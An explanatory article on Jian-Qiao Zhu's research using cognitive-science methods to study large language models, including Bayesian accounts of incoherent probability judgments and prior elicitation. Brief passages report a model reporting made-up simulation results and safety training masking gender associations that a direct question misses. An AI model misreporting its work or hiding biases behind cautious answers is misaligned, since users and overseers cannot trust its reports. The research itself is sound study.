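# Jian-Qiao Zhu on using cognitive science methods to understand AI systems

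## What Zhu and co-authors propose, and the ideas behind it

Large language models (LLMs), which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Most are then trained further to follow instructions. Developers choose the training text and the objective, but the training process sets the billions of numerical connections inside the network, and nobody can tell just by looking at those numbers why a model gives a particular answer. Many companies also keep the connections and the training data private, so outsiders can often only type in questions and look at the replies.

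Thomas Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science at Princeton University, says in Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers must now make sense of a complex system from its behaviour, as cognitive scientists have had to do with people for 70 years. Jian-Qiao Zhu, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, is one of several researchers around Griffiths who have built a research programme on this comparison.

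Zhu came to psychology from economics and finished a doctorate at the University of Warwick in 2019. While at Warwick, Zhu worked with Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater on models of human judgment, including the Bayesian Sampler, in which people estimate a probability from a few mental samples and their prior expectations. Zhu then worked on LLMs as a postdoctoral researcher with Griffiths at Princeton. Zhu now directs the Machine-Augmented Cognition Lab in Hong Kong, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Zhu, Jianqiao*. According to a second staff page, the university's *Prof. Jian-Qiao ZHU*, the goal is to find new ways to predict and explain how people and AI systems behave, and eventually to shape that behaviour.

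### Marr's three levels

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make the general case for the programme. The review has 13 authors, including Zhu, with Alexander Ku first and Griffiths last. They first posted it as *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*. The journal version is in a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on world models in natural and artificial intelligence. Many of its examples come from the authors' own studies, so it is better read as an argument for a set of methods than as a neutral survey.

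The framework comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. As *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* recounts, Marr thought that neuroscience at the time focused too much on circuitry, and AI too much on data structures and algorithms. Neither explained why an organism needs vision. In a 1982 book, he therefore distinguished three levels for analyzing any system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure the system uses, including how it represents information. The implementation level concerns the system's physical form.

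Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, so the order of the items doesn't change the total. At the algorithmic level it might store decimal digits and carry from right to left. At the implementation level it might be made of gears or silicon. Someone who knew only how the gears worked would have trouble explaining why the total is the same in any order.

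Rational analysis is a computational-level method. The researcher predicts a system's behaviour from the best solution to the problem that shaped it, much as a biologist predicts features of a wing from aerodynamics. The psychologist John Anderson described the problem in terms of the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. For an LLM, these correspond to the training task, the training text and the network's architecture.

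Real systems fall short of the ideal, and resource-rational analysis explains their errors as the best they can do with limited computation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how a person with little time might imagine a few possible outcomes instead of working through all of them. That person would then make the errors that small samples produce. Ku and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how much text an LLM should generate before it answers. Zhu and Griffiths have used it to explain why models' probability judgments contradict one another.

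### Predicting errors from the training objective

Developers explicitly specify an LLM's training objective, so rational analysis has a firmer starting point with LLMs than with people. The main objective is autoregression, which means predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) worked out how this objective should affect LLMs' behavior on tasks that seem unrelated to predicting likely text.

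Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable answer to an input is the one that maximises

P(input | answer) × P(answer)

where P(input | answer) measures how well the answer fits the input, and P(answer) is the probability of that answer as a piece of text, whatever the question. In counting or deciphering only one answer fits, so P(answer) should make no difference. But a network's estimate of the fit is imperfect, and wrong answers keep some probability. Suppose that a list holds 29 letters and the network's estimate makes 29 fit twice as well as 30. If 30 is three times as common in text, the product favours 30 by three to two, and the model gives the wrong answer.

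Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 behaved this way when it counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks and found that the pattern was widespread. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes also tended toward more likely text. In one message it replaced the correct word "chanted" with the more predictable "changed", and in a rarely used cipher it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be" in place of a sentence about a university professor. The formula predicts this last kind of answer when the network can extract almost nothing from the input and P(answer) decides the outcome.

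For word lists, GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the number in text (0.84) than with the size of the number (0.70). Frequency and size are hard to separate because small numbers are also common, so the comparison of 29 with 30 is cleaner evidence.

These figures are for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and are now out of date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the work on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model did far better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It often scored as well on unusual versions of tasks as on the familiar ones. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all began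 with the same letter.

McCoy and colleagues did not test o1 on counting, but Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, ran a test similar to the letter-counting one on 205 models. They gave each model a row of identical symbols, lengthened the row one symbol at a time, and found the length beyond which exact answers were no longer the majority. The median limit was 50 symbols, and Claude Fable 5 reached about 317. At least half the models can therefore count well past the point where GPT-4 had trouble, between 29 and 30. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were certain round numbers regardless of the true count, as the frequency account would predict. Other errors do not fit that account. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, answering 197 for 297, even though 197 is not a common number. Reasoning did not generally help, as the median change in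 the limit was zero across the 77 models that Dai and Fan ran with reasoning on and off.

Models that all learned by predicting text also fail in different ways, which that objective alone cannot explain. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,300 short lists to seven such models, all older ones with downloadable weights. In one comparison, a Qwen model counted every 10-item list correctly but only 5% of 11-item lists, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number. A version of Qwen trained on a reasoning model's output kept this preference. When a Llama model miscounted, its answer was almost always too low. Kelly (2026) makes the same point philosophically in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, arguing that naming the pressure that produced a system is not enough to describe the system. McCoy and colleagues drew a milder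 conclusion from o1, that a full analysis must consider every kind of training a model has had.

### Competence and performance

A wrong answer may show that a model lacks an ability, or only that the test failed to bring it out. Linguists and psychologists call the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. Ku and colleagues describe a clear example, in which experimenters asked LLMs to choose between gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, they nearly always chose the option with the highest expected value. Without that reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. A researcher who had tested the models only without step-by-step reasoning might have concluded that they could not weigh risks.

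McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that one task is harder than another for an LLM when both come with the same kind of prompt, not that the model is incapable of either.

Asking for more reasoning does not always reveal more competence, though. People do worse at some tasks when they think aloud, including recognising faces and learning the rules of an artificial grammar from examples. Ku and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning also lowered the scores of LLMs, or of related models that handle images, on tasks from psychological research on this effect.

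### Finding associations that a direct question misses

Good performance can also hide flaws. People who know that a prejudice is unwelcome may not admit to it, so psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone pairs the name of a social group with pleasant or unpleasant words. Faster pairings suggest a closer association in memory. This research is at the algorithmic level because it uses behaviour to infer how a mind organises its concepts.

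Some of the review's authors adapted the test for LLMs. A chatbot's response time would reveal little about its associations, so they instead prompted the model to assign each word in a list, such as home, office, parent, management, salary and wedding, to "Julia" or "Ben". GPT-4 often assigned home, parent and wedding to Julia, and office, management and salary to Ben. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, it answered cautiously and advised against stereotyping.

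Ku and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training had hidden the associations without removing them. The contrast between the two answers is real, but the human test measures reaction times, which are hard to control. The models were given a forced choice instead, and a model could answer simply by reporting which names and words go together in text. The associations would matter if they affected other behaviour, and Ku and colleagues say that the biases do carry over into the models' decisions.

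### Intervening inside the network

At the implementation level, researchers study a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. Some patterns in the activations correlate with a concept, such as a place or a date, but a pattern can be present without affecting the network's answer.

Activation patching tests whether a network's activations at a chosen point help produce its answer. The researcher runs the network on one text and saves the activations at that point, then runs it on a second text and replaces the activations there with the saved ones. If the answer moves toward the one the network gave for the first text, the activations at that point help produce it. Ku and colleagues compare the method with optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control selected neurons in a living brain. They credit it with helping to identify induction heads,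 components that let a network continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Other methods change behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations.

Dai and Fan's counting study shows why the intervention is necessary. In six open-weight models, they could read the running count from the activations with a simple linear formula. But when they edited only the part of the activations that the formula read at the final position, the answer almost never changed. They then replaced all the activations over the last eight to twelve symbols, from an early layer upward, with those from a row of symbols of a different length. This did transfer the count, with one model continuing exactly from the transplanted number in 10 of 13 new cases, and two others doing so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18.

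### Whether the levels stay apart

Ku and colleagues argue that the three levels complement one another. When a model departs from the ideal solution, researchers need to explain the procedure behind its behaviour, and they can test that explanation by intervening in the network. In counting tasks, for example, the frequency of numbers in text predicts some of the wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether the model lost count or had the count and failed to report it. Ait Hou and colleagues found that when a model answered wrongly, they could still recover the true count from its activations 85% to 96% of the time. Many of the errors in those models therefore seem to arise after the model has counted, as it produces its answer.

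Eleni Angelou of the City University of New York doubts that the divisions are as clean as this suggests. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to LLMs, because researchers have to argue for any line they draw between the levels. An essay version of the paper explains that the framework sets no strict boundaries, does not rank the levels, and does not let a researcher infer how one level arises from another or reduces to it.

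Researchers disagree about where to place circuits, groups of components that together carry out a function, which supports Angelou's point. Angelou puts research on circuits at the algorithmic level and keeps the implementation level for hardware, such as processors, memory chips and the rounding errors they introduce. Ku and colleagues put both circuits and activation patching at the implementation level. Even the computational level requires a decision, because an LLM's problem could be to predict text, to follow instructions or to finish a user's job. McCoy and colleagues chose prediction because it takes up most of the training. Angelou nonetheless considers the three levels the most useful tool available for sorting explanations of LLMs.

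Ku and colleagues concede much of this. They write that neural networks blur the line between procedure and physical form, and that resource-rational analysis blurs the line between problem and procedure, since it looks for the best procedure given limited resources. They also mention researchers who think that many features of human behaviour may have no functional explanation.

An imprecise boundary between levels does little harm if researchers report exactly what they measured and altered. Mistakes in moving from one level to another are more serious. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, an essay by an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, describes two. Many techniques treat the strongest signals in a network as the most important, but networks can represent a simple feature more strongly than a complex one that matters just as much to the computation. Researchers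 also replace a network with a simplified version that is easier to interpret. The simplified version may match the original on familiar inputs but make systematically different predictions on unfamiliar ones.

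## Testing whether a model's probability judgments are consistent, and explaining the errors

Researchers can check whether a model's probability estimates for future events are consistent with one another before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a 40% chance of rain and a 50% chance of rain with wind, at least one figure is wrong, because rain with wind can't be more likely than rain. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran this kind of check on four LLMs and tried to explain the errors with a theory of human judgment.

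Probability judgments are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. Coherent judgments can still be inaccurate, such as giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. But Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the true frequencies.

Incoherence can also cost money, through a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If that person will pay 60 cents and 50 cents for bets that each return a dollar if won, they spend $1.10 and are certain to get back $1.00.

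### The procedure

Zhu and Griffiths used 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on a randomly selected day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The rest were political, economic or technological, such as Britain leaving the EU and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, they asked the model separately for the probability of each event, of both, of each without the other, and of at least one. They always instructed the model to reply with only a number between 0 and 1, so it could not reason in writing first.

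Zhu and Griffiths tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 (parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network). They ran each model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. At temperature 0 a model gives its most probable reply, while at temperature 1 it draws a reply at random according to its learned probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. They asked every question five times at temperature 1 to measure this variation.

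They then combined the answers into probabilistic identities, sums that must equal zero if the judgments are coherent. One of them is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The identity holds because "A or B" covers the cases where A happens and the cases where only B does. Averaging the result over all 24 pairs shows whether a model errs in a consistent direction. The test does not require knowing how likely the events really are.

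Psychologists had given people the same test. When an identity adds as many terms as it subtracts, people's judgments combine to about zero on average. With one extra added term, as in the identity above, the average is above zero, and with two extra terms it is about twice as large. All four LLMs showed this pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less than the smaller one, but no model was fully coherent.

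The repeated answers also resembled human ones in that they varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against the mean forms an upside-down U. This is weaker evidence that LLMs resemble people, because any answers on a scale from 0 to 1 must vary little if their average is close to either end. Five repeats also give only a rough estimate of the variance for each event. The height and width of the curve are more informative. Larger models had lower, wider curves, meaning their answers were steadier and less drawn toward the middle.

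### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, had proposed an explanation for the human errors. They describe a person at a village fair estimating the chance of knocking a coconut off its stick. The person remembers or imagines a few throws and counts the successes. If the person imagines only one throw and it succeeds, the count alone gives a probability of 1, which is far too confident. More samples would help, but Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes over 25,000 to be almost certain of getting within 0.02 of the true probability.

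The theory is that people instead adjust the count using a prior, an expectation about what probabilities tend to be. The simplest version uses a Beta(b,b) distribution as the prior, which treats an event and its opposite alike. This is equivalent to adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the count. With b = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds.

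Suppose that a person's underlying belief in an event is p and that they draw N samples. On average N × p of the samples will be successes, so

mean judgment = (N × p + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 8 and b = 1, the formula gives an average judgment of (8p + 1)/10. Suppose a person's underlying beliefs are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.7 for A or B. These beliefs are coherent, since 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0. But the person's average judgments are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the identity now gives 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10.

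The error arises because every judgment contains the same constant, b/(N + 2b), which is 0.10 here. The parts that depend on the beliefs cancel out, but the constants cancel only if the identity adds as many terms as it subtracts. Each extra added term contributes 0.10 to the error.

| Sum that should equal 0 | Extra added terms | Sampler with N = 8, b = 1 | Every answer 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
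| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |

The theory also produces the upside-down U. The variance of a judgment is N × p × (1 − p) / (N + 2b)². In this example, that is 0.02 for a belief of 0.5 and about 0.007 for a belief of 0.1. A larger N lowers the curve, and a stronger prior moves its ends inward. In the theory's terms, the larger LLMs behave as if they took more samples or relied less on the prior.

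Zhu and colleagues regard the bias as a reasonable tradeoff. People who draw new samples for each question would rarely give coherent judgments even without the prior, and the prior makes their individual estimates more accurate as long as it roughly matches the world. This explanation is resource-rational because it attributes the errors to making the best use of a small sample.

It does not cover every kind of incoherence. If the belief in A is p, the belief in not-A is 1 − p, and the two average judgments add up to

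(N × p + b + N × (1 − p) + b) / (N + 2b) = (N + 2b) / (N + 2b) = 1

In this version of the theory, a belief of 0.7 becomes 0.66 and its complement of 0.3 becomes 0.34, so the two still add up to 1. The theory therefore cannot explain why a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to 1.2 on average. A researcher who checked only such pairs would also miss the errors that the theory does explain, which appear when someone separately judges three or more exclusive options, one of which must happen. For three options, the formula gives an average total of 1.1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) lists totals near 1 for two options and above 1 for three or more among the patterns of support theory, another psychological account of probability judgment.

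### Other explanations for the same errors

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain the human errors without a prior. In their theory, probability theory plus noise, people count remembered cases, and their only error is that they sometimes mistake a success for a failure or the reverse. If the chance of misreading a case is d, the mean judgment is (1 − 2d) × p + d. With d = 0.1 this is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as the Bayesian Sampler's mean judgment with N = 8 and b = 1. The two theories give the same mean judgment whenever d = b/(N + 2b).

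The two theories can make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. Zhu and colleagues asked people such questions in two experiments and found that the Bayesian Sampler predicted the average answers better. When they compared the full spread of each person's answers, which theory did better depended on how many samples they assumed. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask the LLMs about conditional probabilities, and they acknowledge that their data do not distinguish between the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they think it fits better with how LLMs learn.

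A cruder model that answers 0.5 to every question gives the same pattern. It will be off by 0.5 for each extra added term, as the last column of the table shows. The Bayesian Sampler makes the same prediction when N is zero, because only the prior is left. Zhu and Griffiths point out that people rarely give the same answer to every question and that LLMs' answers vary too. It is harder to rule out a model that reports its belief p 80% of the time and answers 0.5 the rest of the time. Its mean judgment would be 0.8p + 0.1, which is the same formula. The identities therefore show that something draws the answers toward the middle, but they don't identify the cause.

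The repeated answers could help distinguish between values of N and b that give the same averages but different variances. With N = 80 and b = 10, for example, the averages are the same as before, but the variance is a tenth as large. But in an LLM, the variance also depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses, so an estimate of N from repeated answers would partly reflect the temperature. Nobody has shown what the N samples would be inside an LLM either.

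### Limited computation in people

Zhu and Griffiths have also worked on what limited computation does when new evidence arrives. An early version of the theory appears in Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*. They imagine someone who wants to get as close as possible to the answer that Bayes' rule gives, but who pays a cost, λ, for each unit by which their beliefs change. The best compromise is

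new belief ∝ (likelihood of the evidence)^(1/(1+λ)) × old belief

If λ is zero, this is Bayes' rule. If computation takes effort, the exponent falls below 1, and the person gives the evidence too little weight but the old belief its full weight. Suppose some poker chips are drawn from one of two equally likely bags, and the chips favour the first bag by four to one. Bayes' rule gives the first bag an 80% chance. With λ = 1, the odds are only two to one, or 67%.

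Experiments with bags and chips go back to the 1960s. Across eight papers, people gave the evidence an average weight of 0.47 and their prior beliefs a weight of 0.90, compared with the 1 that Bayes' rule requires for both. Children move closer to Bayes' rule as they get older, and the theory reproduces this if the cost falls with age. But the researchers chose those costs instead of measuring them, so the match with the children's data is a weak test of the theory.

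The full journal article, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), adds that the rule agrees with the predictions of several theories about how people approximate Bayesian inference step by step. All of this concerns people, and the explanation may be incomplete even for them. In *Bias in Belief Updating*, Lin, Zhu and Sanborn found that neither the Bayesian Sampler nor simple rules of thumb seemed to account fully for how people revise their beliefs.

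### Newer models and more computation

The models that Zhu and Griffiths tested are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning first. If limited computation causes the errors, models that can reason before answering should do better. Filbry and colleagues tested this with an invented science task. A model had to identify which of eight fictional proteins it had from the results of up to six experiments, and it was given all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. Every model's probabilities soon drifted far from the correct ones when it answered without reasoning. Recent models came close to the exact answer when they could reason first, and their mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

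In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched an ideal Bayesian reasoner. More computation helped, but the errors models made when answering without reasoning do not closely match the theory of computation-limited updating. That theory predicts that a model will give evidence too little weight, but these models often picked the right protein and gave it either too much or too little probability.

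Filbry and colleagues also found that coherence depends heavily on whether related questions are asked in the same chat. They used forecasting questions, such as whether a film would reach a certain review score, and looked for answers that broke the rules of probability. When they asked related questions in separate chats, as Zhu and Griffiths had done, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs to draw on across chats. A consistent chat is not good evidence of consistent beliefs, because a model that can see its earlier answers may calculate the next one to fit them.

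Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, kept the questions separate and tested seven recent models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X given z)

Here z is something the model must infer from records in the prompt. In one item, several sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close, and the model must judge whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful and 0.742 that it is careless. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these figures in a separate chat and compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the one implied by its other answers.

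GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent, with an average gap of 0.08 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), or about 1.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 was second at 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, was the least coherent at 0.37, about 4.5 times the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol. All of these models reasoned before answering, but longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and when Potash reworded the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers than the others.

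The rewording also separated unstable answers from persistent contradictions, which Zhu and Griffiths could not do because they repeated identical prompts. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but Gemini's remained when the wording changed. Four of the seven models had persistent contradictions that Potash could distinguish from chance, although GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. The estimates are imprecise because they come from 57 items.

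Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is inevitable, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right. A user can measure the gap without knowing the truth, so a large gap is a useful warning of error, but it does not show which answer to trust. When the two clearly disagreed, Gemini's direct answer was usually the worse one, while for Haiku the answer calculated from its other answers was usually worse.

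Almost all the models' persistent errors varied from item to item, with no consistent direction. Potash takes this as a sign that the errors come from each model's own training and not from a shared rule of thumb. The pattern is weaker evidence against the Bayesian Sampler, which also predicts gaps in both directions on this test. In the textile plant example, with N = 8 and b = 1, the direct answer would be about 0.346 and the calculated one about 0.335. Swapping "will close" for "will not close" would reverse the sign of the gap. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to fit it to each model's answers and check whether it predicts the gaps on new items.

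### From predicting text to Bayesian inference

Zhu and Griffiths's case for the Bayesian Sampler over its rivals depends on a link between predicting text and Bayesian inference. If data are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their probability, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti allows the probability of the next item to be written as

p(next | previous) = ∫ p(next | θ) × p(θ | previous) dθ

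where θ is an unobserved quantity behind the data. Predicting the next item well then amounts to inferring θ. Zhu and Griffiths let θ be the probability of the event in the question, with the prompt as the evidence and the model's reply as its estimate.

The order of words in a sentence matters, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that exchangeability may not strictly hold for tokens. They suggest that it may be a useful approximation at the level of meaning. Filbry and colleagues cite research that found that LLMs violate exchangeability, and other work that found that LLMs are Bayesian only on average over different orderings of the evidence. Zhu and Griffiths' argument also assumes that a model truthfully reports its estimate of θ. They present the link as a possibility.

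Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal text predictor, trained on sequences from a mixture of simple random processes with hidden states, can behave as if it uses Bayesian inference to identify which process produced the prompt. The result depends on some further assumptions, and Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, stresses that it does not prove that a model does the same with arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. A sampling process also need not be based on Bayesian inference. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later version of Zhu and colleagues' theory, allows the samples to come from simple records of past frequencies, or even from a representation that is not rational.

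To find out whether a model uses Bayesian beliefs, researchers have to look beyond its answers. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) does this with a task in which a model recommends flights to a user over five rounds and must infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. The paper compares two versions of Gemma 2, a small open-weight model. One learned from the flights the user chose, and the other from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which has to guess when there is little evidence.

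The version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other version and about a third, which is close to chance, for the original model. Its mistakes were also more Bayesian, as it usually favoured the assistant's second choice over its last. Because different beliefs about a user can lead to the same recommendation, the researchers also examined the models' activations. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, and these were more accurate in the version trained on the assistant's recommendations.

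They then altered those activations to insert a particular belief about the user. In the version trained on the assistant's answers, this changed the recommendations to some extent, though no single layer or token accounted for the effect. Transferring that version's beliefs to the other version made the other more Bayesian, but still less so than the first. This is direct evidence that a model can learn such beliefs and act on them, at least in part. But researchers had trained this model on Bayesian answers, unlike the models in Zhu and Griffiths's study.

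## Inferring a model's assumptions from its answers, and using them in an audit

The Bayesian Sampler assumes that people and LLMs have a prior, but it doesn't measure it. An LLM's prior is hard to measure because the model's answer also reflects the information in the question, and because models often don't give a guess when asked for one. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists had used on people and tried it on GPT-4.

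### Iterated in-context learning

The method began as a model of how languages change. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from a few examples and then produces the examples for the next person. Griffiths and Michael Kalish later showed that, after enough learners, the hypotheses follow the prior, whatever the first examples were. This holds if every learner is Bayesian, has the same prior, and draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, the probabilities that result from combining the prior with the data. Psychologists have since used such chains of learners to study what people assume about categories, causes and everyday quantities.

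Zhu and Griffiths replaced the line of people with repeated prompts to one model. To find GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. If it answered 80, they drew a new current age at random between 1 and 80, because a man met by chance could be at any point in his life. They then asked again with the new age and kept repeating the process.

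If the predicted lifespans already follow the model's prior, the ages drawn from them are those the prior would lead the model to expect, so its next predictions also follow the prior. A single age gives little information about a lifespan, so the starting value soon stops affecting the predictions. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. In one task, GPT-4 read how often a gene was active with and without a protein, and estimated the protein's effect. Its prior looked similar to people's. Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 new questions of this kind and tried to predict its answers with Bayesian models. For proteins that switch a gene on, the model using the elicited prior had a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior, which treats all effect strengths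 as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the elicited prior gave a slightly larger error (0.27 against 0.26), though its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested six everyday quantities, including film takings, baking times for cakes and the reigns of pharaohs. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's in all six. GPT-4 did better than people on the pharaohs, whose reigns people tend to overestimate. They made these comparisons by eye, because the earlier papers had published the human results only as graphs.

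Finally, they used the method on three uncertain future events. They gave GPT-4 a year for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, and asked when the event would follow. They then drew the next year for the milestone at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

This assumes that GPT-4 considers every year in that range equally likely for the earlier milestone. If it instead always added nine years to the date in the prompt, the chain would still settle, at an average of 2042, but that average would reflect a belief about the gap between the milestones, not about when either will happen. Even if the assumption holds, the dates describe GPT-4's expectations and are not evidence of when superhuman AI will arrive.

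### Chains that settle without a prior

The coin-flipping task led to a more serious objection. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. That prediction set the chance of heads for the next ten flips. Over the rounds, its estimates of that chance moved toward 0 and 1, as people's had. Taken literally, this result means GPT-4 expected most coins to land on one side almost every time.

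Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model that just repeats the proportion it sees would predict 70 heads in 100 after seeing seven in ten. The next ten flips might include eight heads, moving its estimate to 80. If all ten flips ever come up heads, the model predicts 100 heads, and every later flip is a head. Every chain eventually gets stuck like this on all heads or all tails, even though the model has no expectations about coins.

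Changing the starting value reveals such a model. If its chains start at 70% heads, about 70% of them will end at all heads, whereas chains that sample from a posterior should end with the same distribution from any reasonable start. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting value in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed the check, but their estimates did not cluster at both extremes. On lifespans, all six models that Cui and Yu tested passed. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their work casts doubt on GPT-4's coin result but does not refute it.

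### The Trust Game

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Siyu Yan, Lusha Zhu and Jian-Qiao Zhu (2026) applied the method to a social question. In the Trust Game, two players each start with a sum such as $10. Player A sends some of their money to player B, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and B decides how much to give back. Economists measure B's trustworthiness by the share B returns.

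The researchers asked each model to imagine that it was a behavioural economics researcher, showed it the results of five earlier pairs, and asked what fraction player B would return in a new one. The A players always sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and these amounts were tripled, so the B players received $75 in total. The model's answer then became the chance that each of those 75 dollars would be returned in the next round. The researchers tested 20 models, running 30 chains of 30 rounds from each of nine starting values between 0.1 and 0.9, which makes 270 chains and 8,100 answers per model.

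Suppose that a model's prior is Beta(4,6), which is equivalent to having already seen four dollars returned and six kept. Its best estimate after each round is

new estimate = (4 + dollars returned) / (10 + 75)

If the last estimate was 0.6, about 45 of the 75 dollars come back, and the new estimate is 49/85, or about 0.576. On average, each round moves the estimate about 12% of the remaining distance to the prior's mean of 0.4. The estimate would be about 0.556 after two rounds, 0.457 after ten and 0.405 after 30. Individual chains vary around these averages because the number of dollars returned is random.

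Whether the chain recovers more than the prior's centre depends on how the model answers. If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, the answers end up with the same spread as the prior, a standard deviation of about 0.15. If it always reports the posterior mean, as in the formula, the centre is still right but the standard deviation is only about 0.10. The prompt asks for a single prediction, and the paper describes the answer as an estimate of the posterior mean. Changing the starting value can't show which way the model is answering, because the effect of the start fades in both cases.

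The spread matters because the study compares each model's whole distribution with a human one. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, people returned 37.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.114. A Beta(4,6) prior is wider than that, but if a model with this prior reported posterior means, its answers would seem to match the human spread fairly well. The human standard deviation may also be too small, since meta-analyses usually combine study averages, which vary less than individuals do.

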